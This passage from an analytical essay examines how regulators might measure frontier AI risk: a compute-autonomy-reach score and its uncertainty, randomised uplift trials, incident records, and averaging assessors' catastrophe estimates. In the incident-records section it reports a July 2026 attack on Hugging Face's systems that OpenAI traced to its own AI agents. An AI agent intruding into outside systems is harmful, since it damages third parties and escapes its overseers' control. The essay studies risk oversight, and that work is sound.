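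Suppose a model was trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and has a reach of 0.4. If one assessor rates its autonomy at 0.3 and another rates it at 0.7, multiplying the three numbers gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ for the first and 2.8 × 10²⁵ for the second. The result more than doubles, even though the compute figure is the same and could be exactly right. If stricter rules applied above 2 × 10²⁵, the choice of assessor would determine which rules the developer had to follow.

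Better measurement of compute would barely help. Suppose compute is uncertain by a factor of 1.3 in either direction, autonomy by 1.5 and reach by 1.6. When independent quantities are multiplied, the squares of their logarithmic errors add up:

*(ln total factor)² = (ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.6)²*

The result is then uncertain by a factor of 1.96. If inspectors visited the data centre and measured the compute exactly, the factor would fall only to 1.86.

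Multiplying the scores also assumes that they are on a ratio scale. Halving the autonomy score halves the result, which makes sense only if 0.6 represents twice as much autonomy as 0.3. Assessors who agree that one model is more autonomous than another may have no basis for saying how many times more.

A model's score can also change while the model stays the same. If a competitor releases a system with twice the autonomy of the previous leader, a model that scored 0.7 drops to 0.35 and its measured risk halves, even though the model is no safer than before. Mehta considers this desirable because the scale keeps up with the industry. It might suit a regulator who wants to rank companies.

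Mehta gives each judged factor a range to reflect its uncertainty. In his worked example, a model has 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of compute, autonomy between 0.55 and 0.85, and reach between 0.10 and 0.25, so the result falls between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 6.4 × 10²⁵. The regulator uses the top of the range, so a developer that discloses little gets a high score and stricter rules. This gives developers a good incentive to supply evidence.

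To limit gaming, Mehta suggests assigning scores from standard tables, publishing both the developer's score and the standard one, and using outside auditors. These measures would make assessors more consistent, but assessors who follow the same table can all be wrong if it gives too little weight to something that turns out to matter.

Mehta acknowledges the objection that his metrics are "estimates layered on estimates" and could give false assurance. He answers that they are a starting point, to be calibrated through exercises. Until then, regulators would do better to publish the three factors separately, because a single number in FLOP looks like a measurement and readers may forget that two of the three factors are opinions.

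### Trials with people

Some questions about risk can be answered without a general measure of danger, such as how much AI helps people do something harmful, which researchers call uplift. A randomised trial can measure uplift directly by giving AI to one group, withholding it from another and comparing what they achieve. For biological risks, the participants can do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. The outcome is physical, so the measurement doesn't rely on a model's reports about itself.

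One such trial, with models from mid-2025, involved 153 novices. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core task, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

The trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish the whole task, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a sizeable effect. The difference of 1.4 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 7.5 points, so AI could have nearly doubled the completion rate. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

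A larger trial would take longer and cost more, and the models would be older by the time it ended. The 2025 result is already weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A trial with novices also doesn't measure how much AI would help trained biologists, who may be fewer but more dangerous. Trials are probably the best available evidence on uplift, but regulators need them repeated with current models and people of different skill levels.

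### Records of actual harm

Incident records provide evidence about behaviour outside tests, and they are most independent when the victim keeps them. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack on its systems four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. With only OpenAI's records, the public would have learned of the attack later, and only if OpenAI had noticed it and chosen to report it.

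However, victims can record only the harm they notice. Hugging Face could see an intrusion into its own computers, but not attempts that failed inside OpenAI or attacks on companies with weaker monitoring. A deceived customer may never find out. The number of recorded incidents can also rise because more people use AI or detection improves. A rate would be more informative than a count, but it requires a figure for total use, which usually comes from the developers.

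Incident records are least useful for the worst outcomes. If an event has never happened in *n* independent periods, the highest probability per period that the record leaves plausible, at the usual 95 percent level, is:

*Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

Three years without a catastrophe rule out only annual risks above 63 percent, though the true risk could be far lower. Commercial aviation has a far longer record, but experience alone is hardly enough there either. The AI Futures Project notes that US regulators limit the chance of a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft to one in a billion per flight hour. Confirming that rate from experience alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, so engineers also have to test parts and calculate how failures combine. Nobody can yet divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates.

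### Estimates by risk assessors

The probability of a catastrophe can therefore only be estimated by judgement. Most developers don't state what probability they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve companies. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance, partly because they relied on words such as "severe" without defining them.

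*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a government-run AI project have one team manage the risk and a separate team estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. Under the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling, regulators would take a weighted average of outside assessors' estimates, using the same weights for every company. If three companies each ran at the example limit of 1 percent a month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42 percent, assuming the risks were independent. The AI Futures Project calls this threshold enormously high and chose it to match what it thought the United States could achieve alone, not because it considered the risk acceptable.

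An average is better than one opinion when the assessors make different mistakes. If they share the same information and assumptions, their mistakes will be similar. The remaining error is:

*Error of the average = error of one assessor × √(r + (1 − r)/n)*

Here *n* is the number of assessors and *r* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five assessors reduce the error by only 23 percent, and an unlimited number would reduce it by 29 percent. A regulator would gain more from assessors with different methods and backgrounds than from a larger panel of similar ones.

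The method of averaging also matters. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 10 percent. The ordinary average is 3.5 percent, well above the ceiling. The median is 0.5 percent and the geometric mean about 0.8 percent, both below it. The regulator would have to choose a method before seeing the estimates, or it could pick the one that gave the answer it wanted.

Assessors of rare events also get almost no feedback. People can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains on days with a 30 percent forecast. But if one assessor puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent a month and another puts it at 1 percent, a year without a catastrophe favours the first estimate by odds of only 1.1 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 28 years without a catastrophe, assuming the risk stayed constant, and AI systems will change greatly in that time.

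Assessors could build a partial track record by also forecasting more frequent events, such as security breaches by AI agents or the results of the next round of tests. Regulators could then give more weight to assessors whose forecasts prove accurate. Skill at predicting frequent events may not carry over to an unprecedented catastrophe, but regulators would have little reason to trust an assessor's forecast of a catastrophe if that assessor is regularly wrong about frequent events.
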